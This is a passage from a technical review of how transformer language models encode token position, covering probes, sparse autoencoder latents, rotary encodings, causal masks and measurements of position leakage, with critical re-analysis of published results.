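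The strings were random, so the way texts typically begin cannot explain these trends. The results also qualify Dong and colleagues' conclusion that only about four tokens carry positional information after the first layer. Yu and colleagues discarded the first 30 tokens and still saw the trend begin right after the first attention sublayer. The differences between late tokens at that stage are probably too small to show up clearly in Dong and colleagues' similarity scores.

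### Neurons and sparse features

A single component of the residual stream usually mixes many kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder is a network meant to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents or features, and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Some latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and many researchers suspected that these "dense" latents were artefacts of training.

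Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that some dense latents of Gemma 2 2B, a RoPE model, track position. Using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, they projected each activation onto a latent's direction and computed the rank correlation between the projection and the token's distance from BOS, from the last newline and from the last full stop. They counted latents with a correlation above 0.4 in absolute value as position latents.

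Latents that track distance from a newline or full stop occur mainly before layer 10, while those that track distance from BOS, such as number 697 in layer 5, occur throughout the network. Sun and colleagues inserted extra newlines into a text and found that one of the paragraph latents did not respond to them. It seems to track real paragraph breaks, for which newlines are only a proxy.

A correlation of 0.4 is a modest threshold. Guessing the middle of 1,024 positions for every token gives a root-mean-square error of 296. Knowing the rank of a latent that just meets the threshold would reduce this error to 271. Some latents do better, and a model could combine several, but a latent that just meets the threshold is far from an exact index of position.

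The clearest position-selective neurons in models without position vectors respond only to the first token. One example is unit 7890 in Llama-2-7B's second feed-forward layer, which Li, Jiang and colleagues linked to the attention sink. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* shows that this sensitivity to the first position is general, since the great majority of tokens in LLaMA-7B's vocabulary acquired unusually long vectors in the middle layers when each was the model's only input.

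Models that add position vectors to their input have more specialised units, but we cannot learn from these units how a model infers an index it was never given. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) studied models trained with absolute encodings. In those with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, the most common type of positional neuron switches on and off repeatedly as the index grows. The larger models have no neurons of this type. In one group of ten neurons, each responds to a similar range of positions, shifted from the last, so together they cover the whole input.

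*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the three densest latents in GPT-2 small, which has learned position vectors, all depend on position. One is more active later in the text, another is more active earlier, and the third is most active at the first token. Gemma's latents that track distance from BOS look much like the first two, although Gemma receives no position vector.

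### Place in a list

The most accurate linear probes in this area predict an item's place in a list rather than a token's absolute position. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) gave models a list of 20 objects, each in a named box, and asked which box contained a particular object. They trained a logistic regression at the token that names each box to predict the item's place, from 1 to 20. As a control, a second probe predicted which object was in the box.

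Enouen and Galhotra probed three types of model, each with 665 million parameters. The first used RoPE and full attention in every layer. The second also used RoPE in every layer, but half of its layers could attend only to the latest 128 tokens. The third had the same windows but used RoPE only in the windowed layers, leaving the full-attention layers with no positional encoding. All the probes read layer 15, and the test set was 1,000 prompts that were not in the probes' training data.

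| Model | Place in list, 16K training context | Place in list, 32K | Object, 16K | Object, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, full attention | 94.8% | 94.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| RoPE, half the layers windowed | 91.6% | 92.7% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| RoPE in windowed layers only | 82.7% | 83.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Chance accuracy is 5%, so all three types represent list order well. Removing RoPE from the full-attention layers lowers accuracy by about nine points compared with the second type. The object probe, which serves as the control, does slightly better, so the activations have not become harder to decode in general. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the windowed layers attend to too little of the text to determine an item's place in the whole list, while the full-attention layers have to infer position without an encoding.

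An item's place in a list differs from its token index. If 500 tokens of other text come before the list, the third box is still third, but its index rises by 500. When the items are about equally long, an index accurate to within half an item is enough to identify the place, so a high score doesn't require a precise index. A model could also count the boxes without representing the token index. Varying the length of the items and of the text before the list would separate these possibilities.

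### What can mislead a position probe

The typical content of a text's opening gives clues to position that can mislead a probe, just as it can distort a positional vector. Random tokens remove these clues, so Ruscio and colleagues used them to check position leakage, the variance in attention scores that absolute position explains beyond what distance explains. In Llama, the mean leakage was 0.012 on natural text and between 0.011 and 0.013 on random tokens, so typical content does not cause the leakage.

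Random tokens, however, are unlike the text a language model normally reads and may not activate the same mechanisms. Another control keeps the text natural by starting each input at a random point in a long document, so that the words at index 1 and at index 1,000 come from nearly the same distribution. Researchers can also place the same passage after different amounts of unrelated text and check whether the probe's predicted positions shift by the difference in length.

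A text-only baseline, which predicts position without the model's activations, should be given only a fixed number of recent tokens. These may contain clues to position but not the count itself. If the baseline is given the whole prefix, it can count the tokens and get the right answer every time.

A flexible probe may do part of the computation itself. Chi and colleagues' probe scored above chance even on a network with random weights, so an above-chance score from a nonlinear probe doesn't show that training created a representation of position. The natural control is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and report the difference in scores.

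Using probes of different strength on the same activations also helps. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) did this for small models trained on arithmetic, using linear probes, probes with a hidden layer of 64 ReLU units, and circular probes that read a digit from an angle. One pattern in the results disappeared with the linear probe. Researchers can also remove the supposed source of the signal. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) switched off every rotation in image models with rotary encoding, and the accuracy of probes for a patch's row and column fell from well above 60% to about 8%, close to the 7% expected by chance.

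Haviv and colleagues partly answer this concern. They used the same form of probe for every model and layer, yet its accuracy depended strongly on both, so the probe's flexibility cannot explain the whole pattern. Using a linear probe and also probing an untrained copy of the NoPE model would show how much of the index the trained model makes available to its later layers.

Averages can make weak signals look strong. Suppose that a component drifts steadily by an amount $r$ over the length of the input, and that its values at individual tokens scatter around this trend with standard deviation $s$. The share of the variance due to position is then

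$$R^2 = \frac{r^2/12}{r^2/12 + s^2} .$$

If the drift is a tenth of the scatter, position explains less than 0.1% of the variance. Averaging over 2,000 strings, as Yu and colleagues did, reduces the scatter to about $s/45$, and smoothing reduces it further. The drift would then appear as a clean line, even though the component is nearly useless for locating a single token. But a linear probe that combines 300 such components with independent scatter could reach an $R^2$ of 0.2.

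The same caution applies to positional vectors, which can form a perfect curve even when individual activations lie far from it. The remedy is to test the probe on single tokens from texts it wasn't trained on, and to report the error separately for different parts of the input. For example, Haviv and colleagues' probe was more accurate near the start of the input than later, which its average error doesn't show.

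## Whether the mask, the first token or the rotation supplies the signal

A RoPE decoder could get a token's index from the causal mask, a recognisable first token, the rotation of queries and keys, or some combination. The rotation can't be essential in general, because probes recover an approximate index from NoPE decoders, which have no rotation. Researchers have tested what each source contributes by removing them one at a time, first in encoders, which have no causal mask.

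### Text encoders without a causal mask

In the experiment on filling in hidden words described earlier, Haviv and colleagues removed both the causal mask and the positional encoding. The encoder's perplexity was 147.18, compared with about 4 with positional encoding. Sinusoidal vectors (4.07) and ALiBi (4.00) worked as well as learned vectors.

The result shows that the encoder needed order information, but not that it needed absolute positions, since ALiBi provides only distances and the encoder with ALiBi did best. The high perplexity also has a simpler explanation. Masked language modeling replaces most of the hidden words with the same "blank" token. Without a position encoding, all the blanks enter the encoder with the same vector, and because the encoder is permutation equivariant, they also leave with the same vector. The encoder must therefore make the same prediction for every blank.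 At RoBERTa's usual masking rate, a 128-token input contains about fifteen blanks. Even an encoder that identified all fifteen missing words would have to spread its prediction over them, which gives a perplexity of about 15 if the words are all different.

For *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, researchers removed the mask but kept an encoding. They trained six-layer encoders to fill in hidden words, then fitted a linear probe to predict each token's index in 512-token inputs. The probe's $R^2$ on new texts was as follows:

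| Encoding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| T5-style distance bias | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Learned position vectors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The RoPE encoder's best score corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 122 tokens, compared with 148 for always guessing the middle. But the same kind of probe predicted how far a token was through its sentence with an $R^2$ of up to 0.73. The encoder evidently represents a token's position relative to nearby punctuation much better than its position relative to the start of the text.

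These encoders have special tokens at both ends of the input, so they could in principle use RoPE to measure a token's distance from either end. Filling in missing words may seldom require this. The encoders are also small, and a linear probe would miss an index stored in a nonlinear form.

### A marker and a rotation

Zivanovic, Di Gioia and colleagues (2025), in *Rotary Masked Autoencoders are Versatile Learners*, tested how well a RoPE encoder can recover position when explicitly trained to do so. Their model, RoMAE, is built for data such as measurements taken at irregular times, so its positions can be any real numbers. They gave it ten identical inputs at random positions between 0 and 50 and trained it to predict those positions. In one version, the input also included a learned marker token, always at position 0.

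| Model width | Mean squared error with marker | Typical error with marker | Mean squared error without marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.062 | 0.25 | 200.33 |
| 432 | 0.0057 | 0.08 | 200.33 |
| 720 | 0.0031 | 0.06 | 200.33 |

Counting can't explain the success, because every token always sees the same ten tokens and the marker. The model has to read each token's distance from the marker. Zivanovic and colleagues prove that one head can respond to any chosen distance $r$. Let every token have the query $\psi$, and let the marker have the key $R(r)\psi$. The score between a token at position $j$ and the marker at position 0 is then

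$$\big(R(j)\psi\big)\cdot\big(R(r)\psi\big) = \sum_p |\psi_p|^2 \cos\big((r-j)\,\theta_p\big),$$

where $\psi_p$ is the part of $\psi$ in plane $p$. This score is highest when $j = r$. The marker's share of attention therefore depends on the token's position, and because the marker has a different value vector from the other tokens, the change reaches the residual stream. Several heads with different values of $r$ could cover a whole range of positions.

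Without a marker, the model had to fail because identical tokens stay identical at every layer, whatever the attention weights. Always predicting 25 would give an error of about 208, close to the measured 200.33. But comparing results with and without the marker exaggerates what it contributes. If the ten inputs had been different, the model could have learned all the distances between them from the rotation alone, leaving only their common offset unknown. Ten random positions usually span most of the range, so the best guess at the offset would leave an error of about 9.5.

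In a second experiment, with one token and the marker, RoMAE recovered most positions in ranges of 0 to 100 and 0 to 1,000. Errors rose near the ends of both ranges, especially the larger one. Zivanovic and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned a rule that extends beyond its training range.

For identical tokens, these results and the earlier proofs cover the combinations that matter:

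| Causal mask | Rotation | Marker | Can the model recover the index? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Proof for identical tokens |
| No | Yes | No | No | The same proof, and RoMAE |
| No | No | Yes | No | Permutation equivariance |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | RoMAE |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction |

The marker is necessary here, and either the mask or the rotation can turn it into an index. The mask makes the marker's share of attention fall as more tokens become visible, while the rotation makes that share depend on the marker's distance from the current token. A RoPE decoder with a BOS token has both the mask and the rotation, so finding an index in its activations does not show how the model computed it.

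### The edge of the input as a reference point

When the tokens differ, the edge of the input can serve as a reference point instead of the marker. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* examines four image models that divide a picture into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and use RoPE to rotate queries and keys according to row and column. After four blocks, linear probes identified the row and column of border patches with 95–100% accuracy, compared with 14–56% for interior patches, where chance is about 7%.

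These models also have extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch and might act as markers. With attention to those tokens blocked, accuracy for the edge patches remained between 72% and 91%, so the edge itself must provide most of the reference. For example, a head that usually attends to the patch one step to the left has no such patch in the leftmost column, so its attention goes elsewhere and its output changes.

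The rotation is still necessary. Switching off only the row rotations reduced the row probe's accuracy to chance and left the column probe within seven points of its normal accuracy. Switching off only the column rotations had the reverse effect.

The drop in the interior may help explain the RoPE text encoder's poor results. Every patch in a 14-patch row is within six steps of an edge, whereas a token in a 512-token text can be 255 steps from one. A decoder can detect only one edge, the start of the text, because the mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones.

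### Defining position leakage

*A Circular Argument* (2025), a study of RoPE in image models, questions RoPE's reputation as a purely relative encoding in decoders, since the causal mask alone allows them to recover absolute position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) separates the effects of the mask and RoPE in a simplified decoder with a single rotated plane. It proves bounds on RoPE's attention weights that fall as the distance between tokens grows, while the mask increases the influence of early tokens from layer to layer.

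Ruscio and colleagues tried to measure the contributions in trained decoders. For each head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of a query $i$ and a visible key $j$ from Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. They first predicted the attention score from distance alone,

$$\ell_{ij} = f(i-j) + \varepsilon ,$$

with a separate fitted value of $f$ for every distance. They then added $i$ and $j$ as linear predictors. Position leakage is the resulting gain in explained variance, $\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{base}}$. The free choice of $f$ matters because RoPE's effect on the score is a sum of cosines. If the baseline were a straight line in distance, the added predictors could pick up distance effects that the line had missed.

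At a fixed distance, $i$ and $j$ rise together, so the second model adds only a linear drift of the score with the index. The average leakage across heads is between 0.012 and 0.018, depending on the model, so absolute position explains an extra 1–2% of the variance on average. The highest values for single heads are 0.049 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.108 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.241 in Mistral-7B.

Ruscio and colleagues attribute leakage to two sources. One is the residual stream, because position-dependent activations produce position-dependent queries and keys. The other is the denominator of the softmax. Even if every score depends only on distance, the attention weight is

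$$\frac{g(i-j)}{g(0) + g(1) + \dots + g(i-1)}, \qquad \text{with } g(d) = e^{f(d)},$$

and the denominator has one more term for each additional visible token. If all scores are equal, it grows in proportion to $i$. If $g$ instead starts at 1 and halves with each step, the denominator is 1 at the first token, 1.5 at the second and within 0.1% of its limit of 2 by the tenth. The denominator can therefore distinguish late tokens only in heads with broad attention.

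### Removing the mask and disabling the rotation

To separate the sources, Ruscio and colleagues modified every layer of three trained models without retraining them. They removed the mask, switched off the rotation, or randomly reassigned the rotation speeds to different pairs of components. The average leakage was:

| Model | Unmodified | No mask | No rotation | Reassigned speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
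| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 0.0413 | 0.0388 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 0.0496 | 0.0370 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 0.0391 | 0.0386 |

One analysis attributes the leakage that remains without a mask to the residual stream, and the rest to the mask. On this reading, the residual stream supplies about 35% of the leakage in Llama, 9% in Qwen and 12% in Mistral. Its share also varies with the size of the Llama model, from 18% in the 1B to 35% in the 3B and 36% in the 8B, although total leakage is similar in all three.

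Disabling the rotation more than doubled the leakage in every model. Ruscio and colleagues infer that the rotation normally obscures some of the position information in the residual stream. But leakage is a share of the variance, and removing the rotation also removes variance due to distance, so leakage can rise even if the effect of the index stays the same. If distance explains 60% of the variance and the index adds 1.4%, then without the distance part, the same index effect would be 3.5% of the remaining variance, two and a half times as much.

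If queries and keys share the new assignment of speeds, RoPE still depends on distance. Each pair of components turns through an angle proportional to position, so for the same unrotated vectors, the score depends only on distance. The reassignment was meant to destroy this dependence, but it only gives the model speeds it was not trained with.

### Replacing the first token

Ruscio and colleagues propose that the first token's state is one source of the leakage attributed to the residual stream. Under the causal mask, that state depends only on the first token's embedding. They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B by removing the mask and measuring leakage for queries among the first five tokens.

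| Change, with no mask | Leakage | Relative to no change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 100% |
| BOS embedding replaced with a random token's | 0.068 | 60% |
| First token's state replaced at layer 11 | 0.089 | 78% |
| First token's state replaced at every layer | 0.147 | 128% |

In the last two rows, the replacement was the average state of tokens from the middle of the same text. Replacing the BOS embedding removed 40% of the leakage, so the identity of the first token matters. These results do not explain the other 60%.

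The increase to 128% is harder to interpret. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that the replacement makes a normally constant position vary between texts. But they ran the test without a mask, so the first token could attend to the whole text and its state may already have varied.

Other interventions had little effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction that best predicts the index reduced leakage by only 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the first token reduced it by 8%, compared with 17% for 52 random heads. The researchers conclude that leakage is spread over many directions and heads. Later layers might also restore what an intervention removes. In the image models, the last six blocks rebuilt 50–71% of the spatial structure lost when rotations were disabled in only the first six.

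### Why the shares are unreliable

The published shares are inconsistent with each other. Ruscio and colleagues also calculated, for each layer, the fraction of leakage that survives without a mask.

| Model | Overall fraction | Average of layer fractions | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.50–0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.15–0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.12 | 0.66 | about 0.5–0.9 |

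Every layer of a model has the same number of heads, so the overall fraction must be an average of the layer fractions, weighted by each layer's leakage. In all three models, however, the overall fraction is lower than every layer fraction, which is impossible for such an average. The conclusion depends on which figures are used. In Llama and Mistral, the main source is the mask according to the overall fractions, but the residual stream according to the layer averages.

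The first layer shows another inconsistency. Leakage is defined on the scores before the softmax, which the softmax denominator cannot affect within the same layer. In the first layer, no attention has yet changed either token in a pair, so their score is the same with and without the mask. All the leakage should therefore remain when the mask is removed, giving a fraction of 1. The published fraction is about 0.5 in Mistral and lower in Qwen. Perhaps Ruscio and colleagues analysed attention weights, which do depend on the denominator.

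Their decomposition also assumes that the two sources are additive and that removing the mask eliminates one without changing the other. They acknowledge that this is only approximate, since the activations change too. In a decoder, however, the residual stream gets much of its position information from masked attention in earlier layers. Removing the mask everywhere also removes that information, and the calculation attributes the whole loss to the denominator.

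Removing the mask doesn't make the denominator constant either. If attention halves with each step in both directions, the denominator is about 2 at either end of a long text and about 3 in the middle. The same edge effect could help image models detect the borders of an image.

The measurements cast doubt on the assumption. For queries at the sixth to twelfth tokens in Llama-3.2-3B, leakage was 0.090 without the mask and 0.080 with it, which would make the mask's contribution negative. Ruscio and colleagues describe the two values as statistically indistinguishable, but even equal values would give the mask no share. As an indirect check on additivity, they say that the two changes to the rotation increased leakage by nearly the same factor in every model, but this holds only for Llama (2.88 and 2.71) and Mistral (2.14 and 2.12), not for Qwen (3.24 and 2.42). A cleaner test would keep the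 activations from a normal run and remove the mask only when computing the attention weights of the layer being measured.

A more basic difficulty is that a head can show leakage without any access to an index. Suppose that a head gives one score to the first token and another to all the rest, as an idealised attention sink would. For any given distance, the pair that includes the first token is always the earliest one, so a linear trend in the index captures part of the contrast. Over all visible pairs in a text of $T$ tokens, the leakage is exactly

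$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{3}{T+2} .$$

For 256 tokens this is 0.0116, close to the measured averages of 0.012 to 0.018. For the first five tokens it is 0.43, above the 0.25 to 0.31 measured in the unmodified models. The comparison is rough, because real scores vary for other reasons and the sampled pairs may not represent all pairs equally. Still, most of the measured leakage could come from heads that treat the first token differently but don't distinguish the hundredth from the two-hundredth. This could also explain why replacing BOS had such a large effect, since the first token is the key in a third of the visible pairs among the first five tokens.

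The evidence from comparing architectures is no stronger. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that sliding-window attention lets position information accumulate with depth in Mistral, but they too used version 0.3, which has no sliding window. Even the original version's 4,096-token window would have covered their 256-token inputs.

They attribute Qwen's low residual share to its rescaled rotation speeds. But Qwen, unlike the other two models, also has no BOS token, so its first token changes from text to text. Replacing BOS alone removed 40% of the early residual leakage in Llama, so the missing BOS could explain much of the difference. Running Llama without BOS, and Qwen with the same token at the start of every text, would help separate the two explanations.

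## Whether models use an absolute index or only order and distance

Probes recover a token's index from a decoder's activations, and attention scores vary with the index beyond what distance explains, an effect called position leakage. Neither result shows that the model's predictions depend on the index. The index information may be only a by-product of the causal mask, because each token averages over a prefix of a different length, and almost any such average retains some information about that length. Chi and colleagues' probe recovered position even from a decoder with random weights, which could not have learned to use it.

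Predicting text also rarely requires an index. The next word depends on the last few words, on which of two names came first, and on how far back a bracket opened. When developers cut training text into fixed-length pieces, the cuts can fall anywhere in a document, so it hardly matters whether a word has index 400 or 700. Of the four models that Haviv and colleagues compared, the ALiBi model predicted text best, although the index was harder to recover from it than from the NoPE model. They also split 1,024-token inputs into eight segments, and in every segment the NoPE model did about as well as the model with learned position vectors or slightly worse. Their probe was less accurate late in the input, so a model that needed an exact index might have fallen behind there.

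However, a model whose predictions depend only on distance may still need an index. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a head can compute distance by subtracting one token's index from another's. To show that the index is a by-product, a sceptic also has to explain how the model gets order and distance without it.

### Attention patterns with and without encodings

Kazemnejad and colleagues looked for the mechanism by comparing attention patterns in trained models. They trained decoders of about 107 million parameters on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice and run left" that the model must translate into a sequence of actions. The models differed only in their positional encoding. They then gave two models the same input and compared their attention heads layer by layer.

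At index $t$, a head's weights form a probability distribution over the $t$ visible tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two such distributions are:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_t, Q_t) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, M_t) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, M_t), \qquad M_t = \tfrac12 (P_t + Q_t),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the information lost when one distribution stands in for another. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. If one head attends only to the previous token and another splits its attention evenly between the previous and the current token, the divergence is 0.31 bits. Kazemnejad and colleagues averaged it over the sequence and took the closest pair of heads in each layer:

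$$D^{(l)}(A,B) = \min_{P \in A_l,\; Q \in B_l}\ \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_t, Q_t) .$$

The baseline was a comparison between two NoPE models trained from different random seeds. Among the models with a position encoding, the one with T5's distance-based bias was closest to NoPE, and the ones with sinusoidal vectors and RoPE were furthest away. This held in every layer and for every range of input lengths. The paper concludes that NoPE models learn to represent position relatively.

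The ranking doesn't separate relative from absolute encodings, though, because RoPE is relative and still among the least similar to NoPE. T5 may resemble NoPE because it gives every distance beyond a threshold the same bias, so attention among distant tokens depends only on content, much as it can without any encoding. Kazemnejad and colleagues observed that both NoPE and T5 models attend to near and distant tokens, while ALiBi models attend mostly to recent ones.

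Taking the closest pair also discards most of the evidence. If each layer has 12 heads, only one of the 144 pairs determines the result. Two models that each had one head attending only to the current token would have a distance of zero in that layer, however much their other heads differed. Different computations can also produce the same attention weights. For example, a head that subtracts two indices can produce the same weights as a T5 head that adds a learned bias for each distance.

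### A preference for the start but not the end

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* argues that the mask makes early tokens more influential and does not imitate a positional encoding. Suppose that every layer only averages, with no residual connections. If the second token attends equally to itself and to the first, it keeps half of its own content at each layer, so after ten layers about 0.1% is left and the rest comes from the first token. The paper proves that the first token's content also comes to dominate every later token. The share of original token $j$, for $j > 1$, is at most $C(1-(j-1)\epsilon)^t$ after $t$ layers, with constants $C$ and $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. Real models should show a weaker effect because their residual connections keep adding each token's own content back.

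An experiment tested whether a two-layer network could learn to favour other places. The network received eight items, each followed by its label, and then a query item whose label it had to give. In training, the query belonged to the same class as either the first item or the last, with equal probability. In testing, the researchers put the same new item in two places and counted only one of its labels as correct. They then switched which place counted as correct to see which one the network preferred, and averaged the results over five runs.

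With a causal mask and no positional encoding, the network learned to favour the first position but not the last. With sinusoidal vectors or RoPE, it learned both preferences. According to the study, a mask that could simulate a positional encoding would have let the network learn to favour any position, so the mask only introduces a bias towards the start.

The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The network had no feed-forward layer between its attention layers, and the sequences started with an ordinary item instead of a BOS token. Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction needs both the feed-forward layer and the BOS token, so the failure doesn't contradict their theorem.

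The failure also counts against the use of distance as much as against the use of an index. Every sequence had the same length, and the last item was always two places before the query, so a network could have learned to favour it from distance alone. Larger NoPE models evidently can learn something of this kind. Those that Huang and colleagues trained copied every second or third token almost perfectly at the training lengths, which seems to require attending a fixed number of places back. The two-layer network may have been too small or lacked the right components.

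### How the mask favours nearby keys

Kim and colleagues prove that the causal mask alone makes second-layer attention scores higher for nearby keys, even in a network with no learned weights. This accounts for the similarity between neighbouring tokens that Zuo and colleagues measured, so a sceptic can explain nearness without a counting mechanism.

The simplest case starts with input vectors $x_1, x_2, \dots$ of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Each token's query, key and value are its own normalised vector. In the first layer, a token's score is 1 with itself and 0 with every other visible token. After the softmax, token $i$ gives itself a weight of $e/(e+i-1)$ and each earlier token a weight of $1/(e+i-1)$. Adding the residual connection gives

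$$x_i' = \frac{(2e+i-1)\,x_i + \sum_{k<i} x_k}{e+i-1} .$$

For $j < i$, the dot product of $x_i'$ and $x_j'$ is $2/(e+i-1)$, which does not depend on $j$. The length of $x_i'$ does vary with the index:

$$h(i)^2 = \frac{(2e+i-1)^2 + (i-1)}{(e+i-1)^2} .$$

It falls from 2 at the first token towards 1. Normalisation divides the dot product by both lengths, so the score in the second layer is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{2}{e+i-1} \cdot \frac{1}{h(i)\,h(j)} .$$

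Since $h(j)$ shrinks as $j$ grows, a query gives higher scores to later keys, which are the nearer ones.

| Key index $j$ | $h(j)$ | Score with a query at index 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.0182 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.0290 |
| 25 | 1.12 | 0.0326 |
| 49 | 1.06 | 0.0343 |

These differences are tiny. The 49th key scores 0.016 higher than the first, so its attention weight is about 1.6% larger. In simulations with 50 random vectors, Kim and colleagues found that the pattern was faint in the second layer and much clearer by the third and fourth.

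The formula also shows that the second layer gives nearby keys higher scores because their index is higher, not because it measures distance. The query's index multiplies the scores of all earlier keys by the same factor, so the 49th key outscores the 25th by about 5% whether the query is at index 50, where the keys are 1 and 25 places away, or at index 500, where they are 451 and 475 places away. Kim and colleagues describe the overall pattern as neither relative nor absolute. Scores vary between pairs at the same distance, unlike under a relative encoding, and their heatmap lacks the symmetry that usual absolute encodings produce. A model could therefore favour recent tokens because its activations vary with the index, without any layer computing a number such as 49.

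To see whether training preserves the pattern, Kim and colleagues trained a NoPE model with 1.5 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text. They averaged its second-layer scores over the first 50 tokens of 1,000 documents. As in the simple case, scores rose with the key's index, but the trend was much stronger. Unlike in the formula above, it depended little on the query's index. Simulations gave a similar pattern when the input vectors shared a direction, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the learned weights have the same effect. They couldn't explain why the feed-forward layer reversed the pattern and the next normalisation restored it. Since all the samples were document openings, typical opening content may also have contributed to the trend.

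They then examined three RoPE models, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, using 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. From each average score they subtracted the mean for all pairs at the same distance, so a purely relative pattern would have left nothing. Nothing remained in the first layer, but later layers had a remaining pattern of up to about ±1, compared with typical scores of up to about ±10. An effect of this size could matter, because a difference of 1 between two scores makes one attention weight 2.7 times the other.

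However, the remainder was strongest at the first few keys. As with position leakage, this could mean that the models single out the first tokens rather than track the index throughout the text. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the pattern affects performance.

### Shuffling the earlier words

Haviv and colleagues tried to show directly that a NoPE model uses its positional information. Using their Wikipedia model and 100 inputs of up to 512 tokens, they shuffled all the tokens before a randomly chosen token in each input. The average loss on the chosen token rose from about 4 to about 11. If the loss is in bits, which would fit the model's overall perplexity of 20.97 (4.4 bits), perplexity rose from about 16 to about 2,000. They conclude that the model uses its positional information, because otherwise the loss would have stayed about the same.

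The model made much worse predictions after shuffling, so the experiment shows that order matters, but it doesn't test whether the model uses an absolute index. Shuffling changes which words are next to each other and which word comes last. It doesn't change the number of earlier tokens, so a model that counts from the first position gets the same index for the token it is predicting.

Part of the rise may not require positional information. A model that predicts each word only from the one before it would also fail this test, because shuffling usually puts a different word last. A transformer can make such predictions without attention, since the last token's embedding is already in its residual stream. Keeping the last few words in place and shuffling only the earlier ones would show how much the model depends on their order.

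### Removing position from queries and keys

Dong and colleagues intervened on the positional part of the activations instead of on the text. They split each query and key into a positional vector and a content part, as they did with the values. Write $q_i = p_i + c_i$ and $k_j = p'_j + c'_j$. The content parts average to zero at every index, so in a NoPE model the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}[q_i \cdot k_j] = p_i \cdot p'_j + \mathbb{E}[c_i \cdot c'_j] .$$

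Subtracting the positional vectors leaves only the second term. If nearby words matched each other in content, this term could still produce higher scores at short distances.

They plotted attention over the first 100 tokens for one head in the fifth layer of their TinyLlama models. Without the positional vectors, attention to the first tokens dropped sharply in both the NoPE and the RoPE model. Attention also stopped declining with distance in the NoPE model and became more even in the RoPE model. They reported similar results for many other heads and layers.

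With RoPE, removing the whole positional vector also removes some ordinary RoPE behaviour, because the vector includes the mean over all indices. If all queries share a mean $u$ and all keys a mean $u'$, rotation turns their product into $u^\top R(j-i)\,u'$, which depends on distance even though neither mean depends on position. Dong and colleagues also ran a fairer test, removing only the positional basis, the part that varies with the index. The attention sinks again weakened in both models.

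Their results for decay are less consistent than those for attention sinks, so the effect on decay is less well supported. For Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B, they state that removing the positional parts eliminates the sinks but that "long-term decay is observed". They call this consistent with TinyLlama, although they had reported the opposite for the NoPE version.

The effect of the index-dependent part of the activations on attention can be read as evidence that models use an index, but neither the attention sink nor the decline in attention with distance requires one. For a sink, a head only has to distinguish the first token from the rest. For a decline with distance, the positional vectors of neighbouring tokens only have to be more similar than those of distant ones. This test also measured attention scores, not predictions, so it doesn't show how much the model's output depends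 on either pattern.

Ruscio and colleagues ran more selective ablations on Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the direction that best predicts the index reduced average leakage by only 3%. Removing the heads that attend most to the first token reduced it by 8%, while removing the same number of random heads reduced it by 17%.

Song and Zhong estimated that positional vectors in Llama 2 vary in about nine dimensions, so removing the one direction a linear probe would find may leave most of the positional signal. Attention could therefore still use position even if it hardly relies on that direction, as the first figure suggests to a sceptic. Suppose a model represents an index $n$ in a text of $T$ tokens by three waves, $\cos(\pi u)$, $\cos(2\pi u)$ and $\cos(3\pi u)$, with $u = n/T$. The first wave falls steadily and provides most of the linear prediction, but the other two still determine $u$ almost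 everywhere without it. Ruscio and colleagues also removed the direction at only one layer, whereas their average covers heads in all 16 layers, including any before the removal. When Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku used its character count, they removed six dimensions.

The comparison of heads is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Gu and colleagues found that the first token usually has very small value vectors, so heads that attend mostly to it add little to the residual stream. Switching them off should therefore change less than switching off random heads, whether or not the model uses an index. All three figures also measure only leakage in attention scores. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that they did not link leakage to a fully characterised downstream effect, so even a large reduction would not have shown that predictions depend on the index.

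### Dropping RoPE after pretraining

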